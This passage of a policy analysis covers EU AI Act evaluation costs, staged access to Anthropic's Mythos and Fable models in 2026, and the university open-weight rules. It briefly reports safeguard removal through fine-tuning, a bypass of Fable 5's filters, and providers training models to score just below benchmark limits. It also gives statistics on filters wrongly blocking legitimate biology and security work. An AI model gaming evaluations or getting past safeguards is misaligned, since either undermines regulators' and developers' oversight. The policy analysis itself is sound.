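| One attempt at an AISI cyber task, up to 50 million tokens | About $10 on average, under $60 at most | AISI |
| *EarthVerse*, one model | $43 to $3,272 | *EarthVerse* |
| PaperBench, one agent | About $9,500 | Hugging Face |
| Nine models on nine benchmarks, once | About $40,000 | *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* |
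| The same, repeated eight times for reliability | About $320,000 | Hugging Face |
| Creating the Virology Capabilities Test | About $400,000 | METR |
| Creating LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark | $2.9 million | METR |
| The 2025 biology trial | $1.9 million | METR |

A startup can run an existing benchmark on its own model for a modest sum, especially if the model is small. Designing new tests and recruiting people cost far more, and a smaller model does not reduce those costs.

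Outside evaluators do not seem to publish their fees. The Future Society's 2023 estimate included €138,000 for outside evaluation of a model at 10^25 FLOP. As another rough estimate, two specialists working the Code's 20 business days at €1,500 a day each would charge €60,000 to evaluate one risk and €240,000 to evaluate all four, excluding laboratory work.

On the same assumptions, evaluating 30 models a year would take 4,800 working days, or about 22 people working full-time. That number is small, but few people know both weapons-related biology and how to test a model, and providers all want them in the weeks before a release. METR considers finding skilled staff, especially people who can run complicated trials, a bigger obstacle than money. Large developers can offer evaluators regular work, so a startup with one release a year may have to wait longer for an evaluation.

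### Comparing a model with one already assessed

A provider can skip outside evaluation for a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the provider must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur. Its model must score no higher than the reference model on suitable lightweight benchmarks, apart from small differences that do not materially raise the risk. The provider must also know of no other difference that would make its model materially more dangerous. A provider that qualifies also doesn't have to offer outside evaluators free access after release for that risk.

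The reference model must have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or have passed a full assessment that its provider has reported to the AI Office. There must also be no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Finally, a provider relying on the reference model needs enough information about it. The Code assumes this "for all models developed by the Signatory itself", but for another company's model only if the provider has all the information it would need for a full assessment, "including the model parameters".

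*The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025) explains the purpose using Anthropic's three model sizes. If the company shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and gives Sonnet and Haiku similar safeguards, it has little left to do for the smaller two. This is sensible because repeating every test on a weaker model would reveal little, but it favours established firms. An outside evaluation at €240,000 works out to €80,000 per model for a company with three such models, while a newcomer with one model pays the full amount.

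Open-weight models only partly reduce this advantage. A newcomer can download the parameters, but these do not reveal the training data or earlier test results, which a full assessment may require. The newcomer could still argue that it knows enough about the reference model if it leaves a wider safety margin for what it doesn't know.

Older open-weight models are the easiest to use for comparison. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, for example, in July 2024, well before the cut-off. A newcomer whose model is no more capable than Llama 3.1 405B also has a good case for objecting to the systemic-risk presumption, and it can use much of the same benchmark evidence for the comparison and the objection. The comparison takes effect without a Commission decision, so it can save money while the objection is pending.

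A newcomer with a stronger model needs a more recent reference. A recent open-weight model qualifies as a reference only if its developer has completed the assessment and sent the report to the AI Office, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether it has. In its *EU AI Act* comments on the Code's third draft, Hugging Face argued that small teams increasingly build state-of-the-art models, partly from open components. Those teams may not have a capable enough reference model.

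A reference model can also lose its status, for instance if researchers find that it is more dangerous than its developer thought. A provider relying on it then has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped. A company can anticipate this more easily if the reference model is its own rather than a competitor's.

The Code's security rules are more lenient. A provider is exempt from the security commitment if its model is less capable than at least one open-weight model. This exemption is much easier for a newcomer to use because it requires no inside information about the other model, and it could save the newcomer the cost of a security team.

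### Failing to find an evaluator

The other exception applies when a provider searches early but fails to appoint a qualified evaluator. The Code's example of an early search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If the evaluation takes another 20, a startup has to begin searching at least eight weeks before release.

It is unclear whether the exception covers a startup that finds an evaluator but can't afford the fee. Small firms can ask the AI Office for help but can't count on it, because the office "may" provide help but doesn't have to. Without an outside evaluation, the provider must explain in its report how it met the conditions and allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This is a small burden if the model is far from any dangerous level, but a startup whose model is close to one may need more tests of its own or stronger safeguards.

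A provider that wants to avoid scrutiny could also abuse the exception by offering a low fee or an impossible deadline and then reporting that nobody suitable applied. Without published fees, the AI Office would find it hard to tell such a provider from an honest startup that couldn't compete for evaluators' time.

### Public and shared testing

Several proposals would reduce what small providers pay for testing. They remove different costs, and someone else has to bear them.

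| Remedy | Cost it removes | Who pays instead | What the provider still pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly funded testing | Outside evaluators' fees | Taxpayers | Its own tests and staff time |
| Shared test suites | Designing tests and the software to run them | Charities, governments or a group of companies | Computing and elicitation |
| Government institutes as evaluators | Fees and the search for an evaluator | Taxpayers in the institute's country | Its own tests and support for the evaluators |
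| Reuse of results across borders | Repeating a test for another regulator | Whoever ran the test first | Tests that nobody has yet run on its model |

Public funding of outside evaluations would be affordable, costing €4.8 million a year for 20 small providers at €240,000 each. Public funding would also make evaluators less dependent on the companies they assess. Deciding who qualifies would be difficult, because the EU's definition of a small firm can include very well-funded laboratories.

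Shared test suites save the most where tests are expensive to create. Shared software also helps, and the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* cut evaluation time from weeks to hours by running tests in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines. For their paperwork, developers can use METR's (2025) public-domain template risk framework, which has sections on evaluation standards and "similarly safe" models. But developers may train on public tests, and METR says models beat most benchmarks within months. A startup would also need skilled people to elicit a model's capabilities.

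Uplift trials are well suited to sharing because most of the cost is fixed. Adding another model is easy once the participants are there, so a startup could join for a fraction of $1.9 million. METR proposes running trials perhaps twice a year, with several models in each, paid for by companies jointly or run by government institutes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set a precedent by helping to fund the 2025 trial. METR's proposal assumes that a company can strengthen its safeguards if a later trial goes badly, which doesn't work for open-weight models.

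Government institutes already have tests that a startup could not build, such as AISI's network simulations. The Code's criteria do not require an evaluator to be based in the EU, so a British institute could qualify. However, institutes have good reason to focus on the most capable models, so a startup's model, which is probably harmless, would be a low priority. They would have to reserve some capacity for small providers.

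Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, calls for shared technical standards and mutual recognition of assessments between countries. Prović works at the AI Office but was not writing on its behalf. McFadyen and colleagues' findings show that recognition would require regulators to agree on the token budget, the tools and the number of attempts, or at least record them, because a score means little without them. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) offers a common format for these records and estimates that about 230,000 evaluations would cost $221,000 to $368,000, depending on the model. Hugging Face, which hosts the project's repository, argues that using each expensive result even twice would save more than all the methods for shortening benchmarks.

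Large developers would gain most if regulators accepted test results from other countries. A startup just above the EU's threshold would have few tests to repeat, because the American and Korean thresholds are ten times higher.

The AI Office could help such a startup more directly by using the reports it receives on assessed models to publish benchmark scores for each risk. A small provider whose model scores below them may then treat it as similarly safe, without needing inside information about a competitor's model. The AI Office would have to pay to update the scores as elicitation improves, and to run spot checks with unpublished tests, because some providers would otherwise train their models to score just below the limit.

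## Restricted access to designated models

When tests suggest that a model could help someone attack computer networks or make a biological weapon, its developer can restrict who uses the model, what they use it for, or both. Anthropic tried both with its Mythos models in 2026 and has published who got access, when and at what price. It first restricted the models because of its own assessment of the danger, not because a law required it.

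### From a test result to a limit on users

A developer that can't control what people ask a dangerous model can still restrict who uses it. It can release the model in stages, starting with selected partners, and check the identity of later applicants. If it develops filters it trusts, it can open the model to everyone and block the dangerous topics instead.

Anthropic uses smaller AI systems, which it calls classifiers, to check requests and answers for risky content. When one detects a risky topic, a weaker model usually answers instead. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets the classifiers to catch some requests that are probably harmless, because a narrower filter would miss more dangerous ones.

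A developer may also limit fine-tuning, because it can remove a model's safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites an experiment in which researchers removed a closed model's safeguards through its fine-tuning interface. Anthropic filters requests that look like attempts at distillation. It says it is concerned about rival developers in authoritarian countries, but a startup that wants to train a small model on a large model's answers could trigger the filter too.

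EU law mostly lets providers of systemic-risk models choose how to reduce the risks, but Mondaq notes that the guidance suggests staged access, vetted users, monitoring for misuse and keeping model parameters private. A provider can therefore cite the law to support a restriction that the law does not strictly require. Anthropic imposed its first limits in April 2026, four months before the Commission could enforce the rules, so the threat of a fine was probably not the main reason.

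In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a framework for sharing new models with the government before release. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* describes the framework as voluntary. But ten days later, the government imposed a binding limit on two of Anthropic's models.

### The Mythos models from April to November 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April without releasing it to the public. Anthropic said, according to Willison (2026), that the model was so good at security research that the software industry needed time to prepare. Access came through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations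 got access. WaveSpeed, an AI vendor, quotes Anthropic's documentation as saying that access was by invitation only, so a small security company could not apply.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, choosing them by how much damage an attack on their software could do. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations* adds that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly joined. Anthropic also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such capabilities, so the 200 or so organisations it had admitted were at most about 0.1% of them.

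A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong filters on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and gave its Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some filters lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a general release.

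On 12 June, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards, the US government issued an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. It later reported that several weaker models could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's tests.

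The government restored access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day, but Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for the remaining Glasswing partners, including those abroad. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

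Anthropic then widened access in steps. In August, it narrowed the biology filter and let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a separate product, Claude Security. On 1 September it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and in October it opened Mythos to applications from security professionals in general. In November it released the current models, Fable 5.2 for the public and Mythos 5.2 for vetted users.

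The price fell too. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The two models released in June each cost $10 and $50, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page lists $8 and $40. A scan that reads 100 million tokens of code and writes 10 million would have cost $3,750 in April and costs $1,200 now. The early partners could also draw on up to $100 million in credits, so a small firm outside that group would have had to pay full price even if Anthropic had given it access.

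### What an applicant needs

Security professionals apply for access through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers. Each tier covers the Mythos models and loosens the filters on the company's Opus and Sonnet models.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Test attacks on systems such as power grids and bank transfers |
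| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Account | Any paid plan | Enterprise or API | Enterprise or API |
| Users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Main security controls | Multi-factor login, access keys replaced weekly | Phishing-resistant login, company devices, network controls, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
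| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant login, such as a physical security key, and ban long-lived access keys. All tiers require Anthropic to retain data on how members use the models, unless the organisation already has an exemption.

According to the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page, Anthropic considers the legal environment an applicant works in and the risk that someone could force the applicant to share its access. It is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. However, it moved existing Glasswing members into that tier without a new application for current models, so those invited in April or June skipped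 the hardest review.

OpenAI also offers looser filters to users it trusts through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. According to the program's page, OpenAI considers biosafety, security and the intended use, and applicants request a form from their account representative. Members get more detailed answers on topics with both harmless and dangerous uses, but requests linked to weapons stay blocked. A new biotechnology firm without a service agreement would have to get one before it could apply.

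OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber seems easier to join. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu reports having enrolled in it and calls Anthropic's programme similar. But users who want access to both companies' models must go through two separate checks.

### How four applicants would fare

A two-person startup that wants to secure its own software has a good chance of getting Defense Access. It needs a registered business, an account on its own email domain if it has one, and modest security controls. If it sells test attacks to clients, it needs Red Team Access and a separate approval for client work. One accepted credential is a recent credit, in the firm's own name, for reporting a flaw to the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities. Without that or a similar credential, the firm must use the small-firm route, which requires it to be at least a year old,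 advertise its services publicly, show recent client work and have two certified testers, so both founders would need a certificate. They would also have to pass background checks. The rules are hardest on a firm in its first year, because it can't use the small-firm route.

A small hospital would not have met the standard for Glasswing, since Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most members' software could affect more than 100 million people. It can now apply for Defense Access, which Anthropic recommends for most operators of critical infrastructure. The application is simple, but the hospital needs someone who can set up the new login system and use the model's findings. Because of the retention rule, it also has to consider whether its security logs contain patient data. Any outside testers who check its network must apply for access themselves.

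The hospital may benefit more from tools that other companies build on Mythos. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that a user who receives only a patch or an alert poses much less risk than one who can instruct the model directly. However, Claude Security scans only code that the customer owns, and a small hospital buys most of its software, so the hospital's suppliers would have to run the scans.

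The sole maintainer of an open-source project can get Defense Access with a paid personal plan, a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie. This excludes maintainers who won't reveal their legal names to the company. Individuals can't get Red Team Access, so a maintainer who wants to write a working attack to prove that a flaw is serious may still be blocked. In August, Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, but it started with a few large grants to organisations that help maintainers, so a lone volunteer is more likely to receive a patch from one of them than a grant.

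A university outside the United States can apply as an organisation. Its account administrator has to submit the application, so a lab on a university-wide account depends on the central IT department. For Red Team Access, Anthropic lists the evidence it expects from companies' internal teams, testing firms and government teams. An academic group that studies attacks fits none of these descriptions well, although published research counts as partial evidence for an internal team. The group's country may also count against it. June's order showed that a government can remove foreign users within hours.

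Biologists at that university had to wait longer than its security researchers. Anthropic's separate Life Sciences Verification Program was still invitation-only in early September, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1*. By November, researchers could apply. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* had offered up to $50,000 in credits per project, but biologists and chemists were still limited to the weaker Opus-class models.

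### How often filters block legitimate work

Anthropic reported in June that Fable 5's filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This average covers all users, most of whom never ask about viruses or hacking. If 4% of sessions concerned biology and all of them triggered the filters, the average would still be below 5%, but biologists would lose access to the stronger model in each of those sessions.

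Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned that queries were being rerouted. On 7 August, Anthropic said that an improved filter had cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in its tests. This mainly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so Anthropic said the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

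The 85% figure also depends on what counts as a mistake. If the filter blocks a vaccine researcher's question about how a virus enters cells, Anthropic may count the block as correct because the topic is relevant to both medicine and weapons, even though the researcher has lost a legitimate answer. A company could therefore reduce its measured error rate to nearly zero and still block much of a scientist's work.

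*A Biosecurity Agent* (2025) describes a prototype safety system for language models in the life sciences. At one setting, the system's filter caught 60% of harmful requests and wrongly blocked 6.7% of harmless ones. At that rate, a researcher who asks 20 harmless questions has a 75% chance of at least one wrongful block, if the errors are independent. A stricter setting resisted manipulation better but blocked more harmless requests.

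The share of all blocks that are wrongful depends on how rare misuse is:

wrongful share of blocks = f(1 − h) / (f(1 − h) + r × h)

where f is the rate at which the filter blocks harmless requests, r is the rate at which it catches harmful ones, and h is the share of requests that are harmful. If one request in ten is harmful, half of this filter's blocks are wrongful. If one in a thousand is harmful, 99% are. A filter for a rare danger will therefore mostly stop innocent people unless its error rate is extremely low, and whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the harm it prevents would be.

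There is less evidence on security work. After the June suspension, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The company acknowledges that the filter also flags more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging, but gives no rate. Reclaim Security, a vendor in Anthropic's programme, says the default safeguards can interrupt defensive research, though it has an interest in advertising its membership. No independent study appears to have measured how often Fable blocks the work of practising biologists or security staff. Such a study could have specialists submit a sample of their ordinary requests to Fable and Mythos, and count how many the filters flagged.

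Anthropic's own benchmarks suggest that the filters reduce performance mainly in a few fields. On a test of scientific computing tasks, Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%, so the filters lower the score by less than one percentage point. When set to block requests rather than pass them to a weaker model, Fable 5's filters stopped the model from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks.

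For a specialist, looser filters may matter more than access to the strongest model. In Anthropic's test of protein design, Mythos 5.2 scores 85.1% and Opus 5.5 without safeguards scores 82.6%. On a test of finding known software vulnerabilities, the scores are 89.6% and 81.3%. A verified user limited to Opus 5.5 would give up relatively little, especially in biology. An unverified user of Fable 5.2 gets an older model on blocked topics, either Opus 4.8 for security or Opus 5 for biology, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. Developers using the API have to set up this fallback themselves.

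Switching models can also spoil research. If the filter reroutes some questions in a study, the results come from two models. IntuitionLabs advises researchers to record the exact model and every fallback, and to repeat important analyses.

### The case for restricting access

How much these users have lost depends on what the developer would otherwise have done. If Anthropic would have released the model to everyone, users outside Glasswing lost access in April. But Anthropic says it lacked strong enough safeguards for a general release, so the realistic alternative may have been to give the model to nobody. In that case, vetting helped the users it admitted and hurt the rest only if it gave their competitors an advantage.

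Anthropic estimates that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for all users. Programmers and financial analysts got the model sooner because biologists did not get its full abilities. That seems reasonable for a short period, but it becomes harder to justify the longer scientists wait for a way to apply for full access.

Restricting access is also meant to give defenders a head start. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. By June, Glasswing's members had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. A small hospital benefits when Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, even if nobody there uses Mythos.

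That benefit depends on flaws being repaired, and Anthropic says checking and patching them has become the bottleneck. A head start does little for an organisation that installs updates a year late. It also doesn't help with software that only a few small organisations use, because Glasswing members had no reason to scan it. The chief product officer of ArmorCode, a security company that joined Anthropic's verification programme, complains in SecurityBrief that attackers never waited for permission to use powerful AI, while defenders had to work with weaker tools.

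The case for restricting a model also depends on how much more it can do than freely available tools. Weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could also find the flaws described in Amazon's report. Blocking Fable users from that work gave defenders little protection, because an attacker could have used Kimi. The case is stronger for long, complex attacks, which only the most capable models can carry out.

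### Proposals for fairer access

Developers currently decide who is trustworthy. *MAIAM* would give that job to public bodies such as national AI safety institutes. It sorts AI systems into one tier for learning, open to everyone, one for research and development, with identity checks that tighten as capability rises, and one for the most powerful systems, available only to vetted organisations. A system's tier is the highest one indicated by any of four scales:

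tier = max(capability, autonomy, danger of the field, use and safety record)

Public criteria would let a startup know in advance what it has to show. But basing a model's tier on its highest rating leads to strict results. A fairly weak model that works for long periods without supervision could end up in the top tier because of its autonomy alone, and small firms would then need vetting for a tool they can use freely today. *MAIAM* provides separately for auditors and people who test models for weaknesses, who would get structured access in both upper tiers.

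In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose checking biologists' identities more and filtering their questions less. They argue that filters are poorly suited to biology because nobody can yet reliably predict what a biological design will do. In their scheme, modelled on banks' checks against money laundering, research institutions would vouch for users. This would help an unknown doctoral student at a recognised university in Brazil or Kenya, who could rely on the university's reputation. Independent researchers and startups would need another body to vouch for them, and universities would have to pay for the checks.

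NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) matches checks to each tool's risk, so a scientist using a low-risk tool would face fewer. It also argues that hosting tools behind an API with suitable oversight can widen access as well as control it. A small lab may find a hosted tool easier to use than one it must install and run itself, but it would depend on the host to keep the service available.

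An independent body could vet a person or firm once and issue a credential that Anthropic, OpenAI and others all recognise, so a two-person startup would file one application instead of several. Anthropic already accepts outside evidence such as testing accreditations and CVE credits. The vetting body would need to share news of misuse quickly, because an applicant it wrongly approved could gain access to several companies' models at once.

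Applicants also need a way to challenge a refusal. If Anthropic refuses an application, the applicant can reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence, but can't edit a submitted application. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. A simple appeal would give the applicant a reason, a chance to correct mistakes and a decision by someone who had not handled the original application. Some reasons would have to stay vague to avoid helping impostors, but most honest applicants probably need to know only which document was missing.

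A quota reserving a fixed share of reviews for universities, small firms and public services could protect small users when reviewers are short of time. Anthropic's Red Team reviews are already running late because of high demand. A developer could also publish approval rates and waiting times by country and size of applicant to show whether small or foreign applicants fare worse than large American ones, which is not clear from the published criteria alone.

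## University labs and open-weight releases

A university lab that can't get full access to a closed model can download an open-weight one or train its own. If it trains and shares a model, it may become a provider under the AI Act. This depends mainly on how it releases the model, because the Act has no general exemption for universities.

### When research falls outside the Act

The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 2(6) separately excludes models developed and used only for scientific research. A lab can therefore train a language model, experiment on it and publish its findings without writing any of the documents the Act requires from providers.

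Using the model inside the university does not usually trigger the duties either. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, from April 2025, quotes a recital that exempts purely internal processes, as long as they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A lab that uses its model to sort its own archive meets these conditions, but a university that uses it to rank applicants for admission probably does not. The exemption does not cover systemic-risk models.

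The rules are less clear when a lab shares its model. A model reaches the market when someone first supplies it in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", even if no one pays. Uploading a model to a public repository normally counts, but the European Commission calls for a case-by-case assessment and refers to its *Blue Guide*, a handbook on EU product rules. Under the *Blue Guide*, a non-profit body can engage in commercial activity if it operates in a business-related context, and the relevant factors include how regularly it supplies the product and its intentions in doing so.

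A lab that posts a model once so that others can check a paper's results has a good argument that it is not engaged in commercial activity. The argument is much weaker for a lab that releases a new version every few months and encourages companies to build on it. Many academic projects fall between these two cases, and no court appears to have ruled on where commercial activity begins.

### A threshold moved to spare academic models

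Small models aren't subject to capability-based risk designation because they don't count as general-purpose. In its April 2025 consultation, the AI Office proposed presuming that a model was general-purpose if it could generate text or images and had taken more than 10^22 FLOP to train. The final guidelines, published that July, raised the threshold to 10^23 FLOP.

The AI Office had based the lower figure on four models with roughly a billion parameters or more:

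| Model in the consultation | Training compute (FLOP) | In the final guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, 1.1 billion parameters | 2 × 10^22 | Removed |
| Language model, 1 billion parameters | 3 × 10^21 | Removed |
| Language model, 3.8 billion parameters | 7.5 × 10^22 | Kept |
| Image model, 1 billion parameters | 1.2 × 10^23 | Kept, rounded to 10^23 |

The European Commission explains in a footnote that non-commercial groups, such as academic labs and research non-profits, had trained the smaller examples purely for research. It decided that such models were not representative of those the Act should cover. The Commission does not name the models, but the details match TinyLlama, from the Singapore University of Technology and Design, and Pythia, from the non-profit EleutherAI. It then added six commercial-scale language models, all above 10^23 FLOP.

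At the rental price of $4 per chip-hour assumed earlier, 10^22 FLOP costs about $11,000, which a modest research grant could cover, and 10^23 FLOP costs about $110,000. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. Under the final rule, a lab that trains such a model will normally stay outside the model rules, even if it publishes the weights.

The change also helped labs that fine-tune other people's models. The AI Office had proposed treating anyone who modified a model as a provider once they used a third of 10^22 FLOP, which would cost about $3,700 at the same computing price. Under the final guidelines, the lowest cutoff is ten times higher and applies only as the fallback described earlier.

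The Commission changed the threshold because of its effect on academics, one of the few times it has changed a rule for that reason. The change applies to everyone, so a company with a small model benefits as much as a university does, while a well-funded lab that trains a larger model does not benefit. The threshold is also only indicative, and a model below it can still count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

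### Several universities, one provider

Universities often share the work and cost of a large model. When a consortium releases one, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, though it may decide that the provider is the consortium itself.

Charles University in Prague, for example, coordinates OpenEuroLLM, in which about 20 universities, companies and computing centres are building open models for European languages. If the usual rule applies, the university would be responsible for the copyright policy and training-data summary of any general-purpose model the project places on the market, even if partners in other countries collected most of the data. Any fine would also fall on the university.

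A provider's duties can outlast the research project that produced the model. The provider must apply its copyright policy throughout the model's life and, unless it is exempt, keep the technical documentation up to date. A research grant may end after three years, and the doctoral students who prepared the data have often left by then. The project partners can reduce the risk that these duties go unmet by agreeing at the start who keeps the data records, who uploads the model and who will pay for updates after the grant ends.

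The Commission does not require providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 to retrain them, or to remove what the models learned from particular data, if this is impossible. Providers also don't have to reconstruct missing information about the training data if this would be a disproportionate burden, but they must disclose and justify the gap.

### What the open-source exemption covers

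A lab that does become a provider can use the open-source exemption if its model has no systemic risk. The exemption removes the documentation duties and the need for an EU representative, but the lab still needs a copyright policy and a training-data summary. The European Commission reasons that open weights let people examine the model but reveal little about its training data or whether the developer respected copyright.

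The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations, such as universities, copy and analyse works they have lawful access to for scientific research, even if the owner objects. Others must respect the owner's opt-out, and model providers must have a copyright policy for identifying and honouring opt-outs. It is unclear whether a lab that collected data under the research exception can release a general-purpose model trained on it without removing the opted-out works. Removing them later could require retraining the model, so a lab that may want to release its model should decide how to handle opt-outs before it collects the data.

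The exemption also requires the lab to publish the weights, the model's architecture and information on how to use the model. That information should cover at least the kinds of input and output the model handles, what it can and can't do, and the tools needed to build it into a product. A good research release would include much of this anyway.

### The licence trap

Universities often release models for research only, or let academics use them free while charging companies. Neither arrangement qualifies as open source under the Act. The table applies the Commission's guidelines to common ways of releasing a model that has no systemic risk.

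| How the lab releases the model | Exempt? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Free download, any use allowed, authors credited | Yes | Anyone can use, change and share it |
| Research or non-commercial use only | No | The licence restricts use |
| Free for academics, paid for companies | No | This counts as charging for the model |
| Free weights, with optional paid support | Yes | Users can do without the support |
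| Available only on the lab's own website, with adverts | No | This counts as charging, and the weights aren't public |
| Free download after an identity check for safety | Yes, if the check is fair | The lab can't unfairly exclude people, for example by country |
| Free download for users who give personal data for the lab's statistics | No | Only data collected strictly for the model's security is allowed |
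| Free download, with a ban on certain dangerous uses | Yes, if proportionate | Narrow safety terms are allowed |

A lab can easily break the rule on personal data by accident. For example, it might ask people for their name and employer before they download a model, so that it can show its funder who uses the model. Under the guidelines, the lab could lose its exemption for doing this.

A research-only licence strengthens the lab's argument that it supplies the model for science and not in the course of a commercial activity, which would mean the Act's model rules don't apply. But if the Commission rejects that argument, the licence also rules out the exemption, and the lab must produce every document required of the lower tier. A lab with a permissive licence has a weaker argument that the rules don't apply, but much less to do if they do.

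A university releasing a general-purpose model above 10^23 FLOP is usually safer using a permissive licence, with the copyright policy and the data summary. It gives up licence fees from companies but can still charge for optional support.

### Apertus, a public model near the upper tier

Apertus shows how close a public project can get to the systemic-risk threshold. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which implies about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. That is 63 times the threshold for general-purpose models and 63% of the threshold for systemic risk. An estimate 30% higher, about 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP, would still be below the second threshold.

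The developers chose Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that allows commercial use, so if they are providers under the Act, the exemption spares them the technical documentation and the EU representative that a Swiss provider would otherwise need. They published the model with a summary of its training data and a document on the Code of Practice. They also removed data from websites that had since opted out of AI crawling, which a commercial developer might have kept. They would struggle to claim that the release was purely scientific, because the Swiss telecoms company Swisscom offers the model to business customers.

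A somewhat larger successor would cross the upper threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A model trained on the same 15 trillion tokens would reach it at about 111 billion parameters, and one with the same 70 billion parameters would reach it at about 24 trillion tokens. Either increase would be a natural next step for the project, and the model would still not be close to the largest commercial models in scale.

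The developers would then have to notify the Commission, and the open-source exemption would no longer apply. They would probably have a good case for objecting, but they would have to meet the upper-tier duties in the meantime. The Future Society's dated estimate of the cost for a model at the threshold was €981,000. A university that releases its model for free can't recover that from sales, so a public funder or the research budget would have to cover it. A funder planning such a model should include the cost in the grant, or ask the developers to stay just below the threshold if the extra training would add little.

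### Biological models

The Act's model rules are designed mainly for language and image models. Some university labs instead train models on protein or DNA sequences. Scientists use these models to design medicines, but they could also help someone design a pathogen.

From October 2023 to January 2025, the United States had a much lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that Executive Order 14110 required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^23 FLOP for these models, compared with 10^26 FLOP for others. Developers also had to disclose their cybersecurity and risk management practices.

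A threshold a thousand times lower makes sense if a specialised model needs much less compute to become dangerous in its own field, but it also covers many more university labs. A biology lab could pay for a run of 10^23 FLOP with a grant, whereas hardly any university could afford one of 10^26. The duty was fairly light, since it required a report and did not limit what the lab could train or publish.

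The non-profit Arc Institute and several universities released Evo 2, an open-weight model, in February 2025, a month after the order's repeal. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the same formula, training took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which would have been well above the lower threshold. The developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. This makes the model less useful for designing such viruses, but because the weights are public, the developers can't stop others from training it further on the missing data.

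The European Act would probably not treat Evo 2 as a general-purpose model, despite its compute. The European Commission's test covers models that generate language, or images or video from text, and its guidelines exclude a model of weather or physical systems trained with 10^24 FLOP. The guidelines do not mention biological sequences, but a model that only reads and writes DNA seems closer to the weather model than to a chatbot. California's SB 53 also has no lower compute threshold for biological models. The developers of some of the riskiest academic models therefore have fewer duties under these laws than the makers of a mid-sized chatbot.

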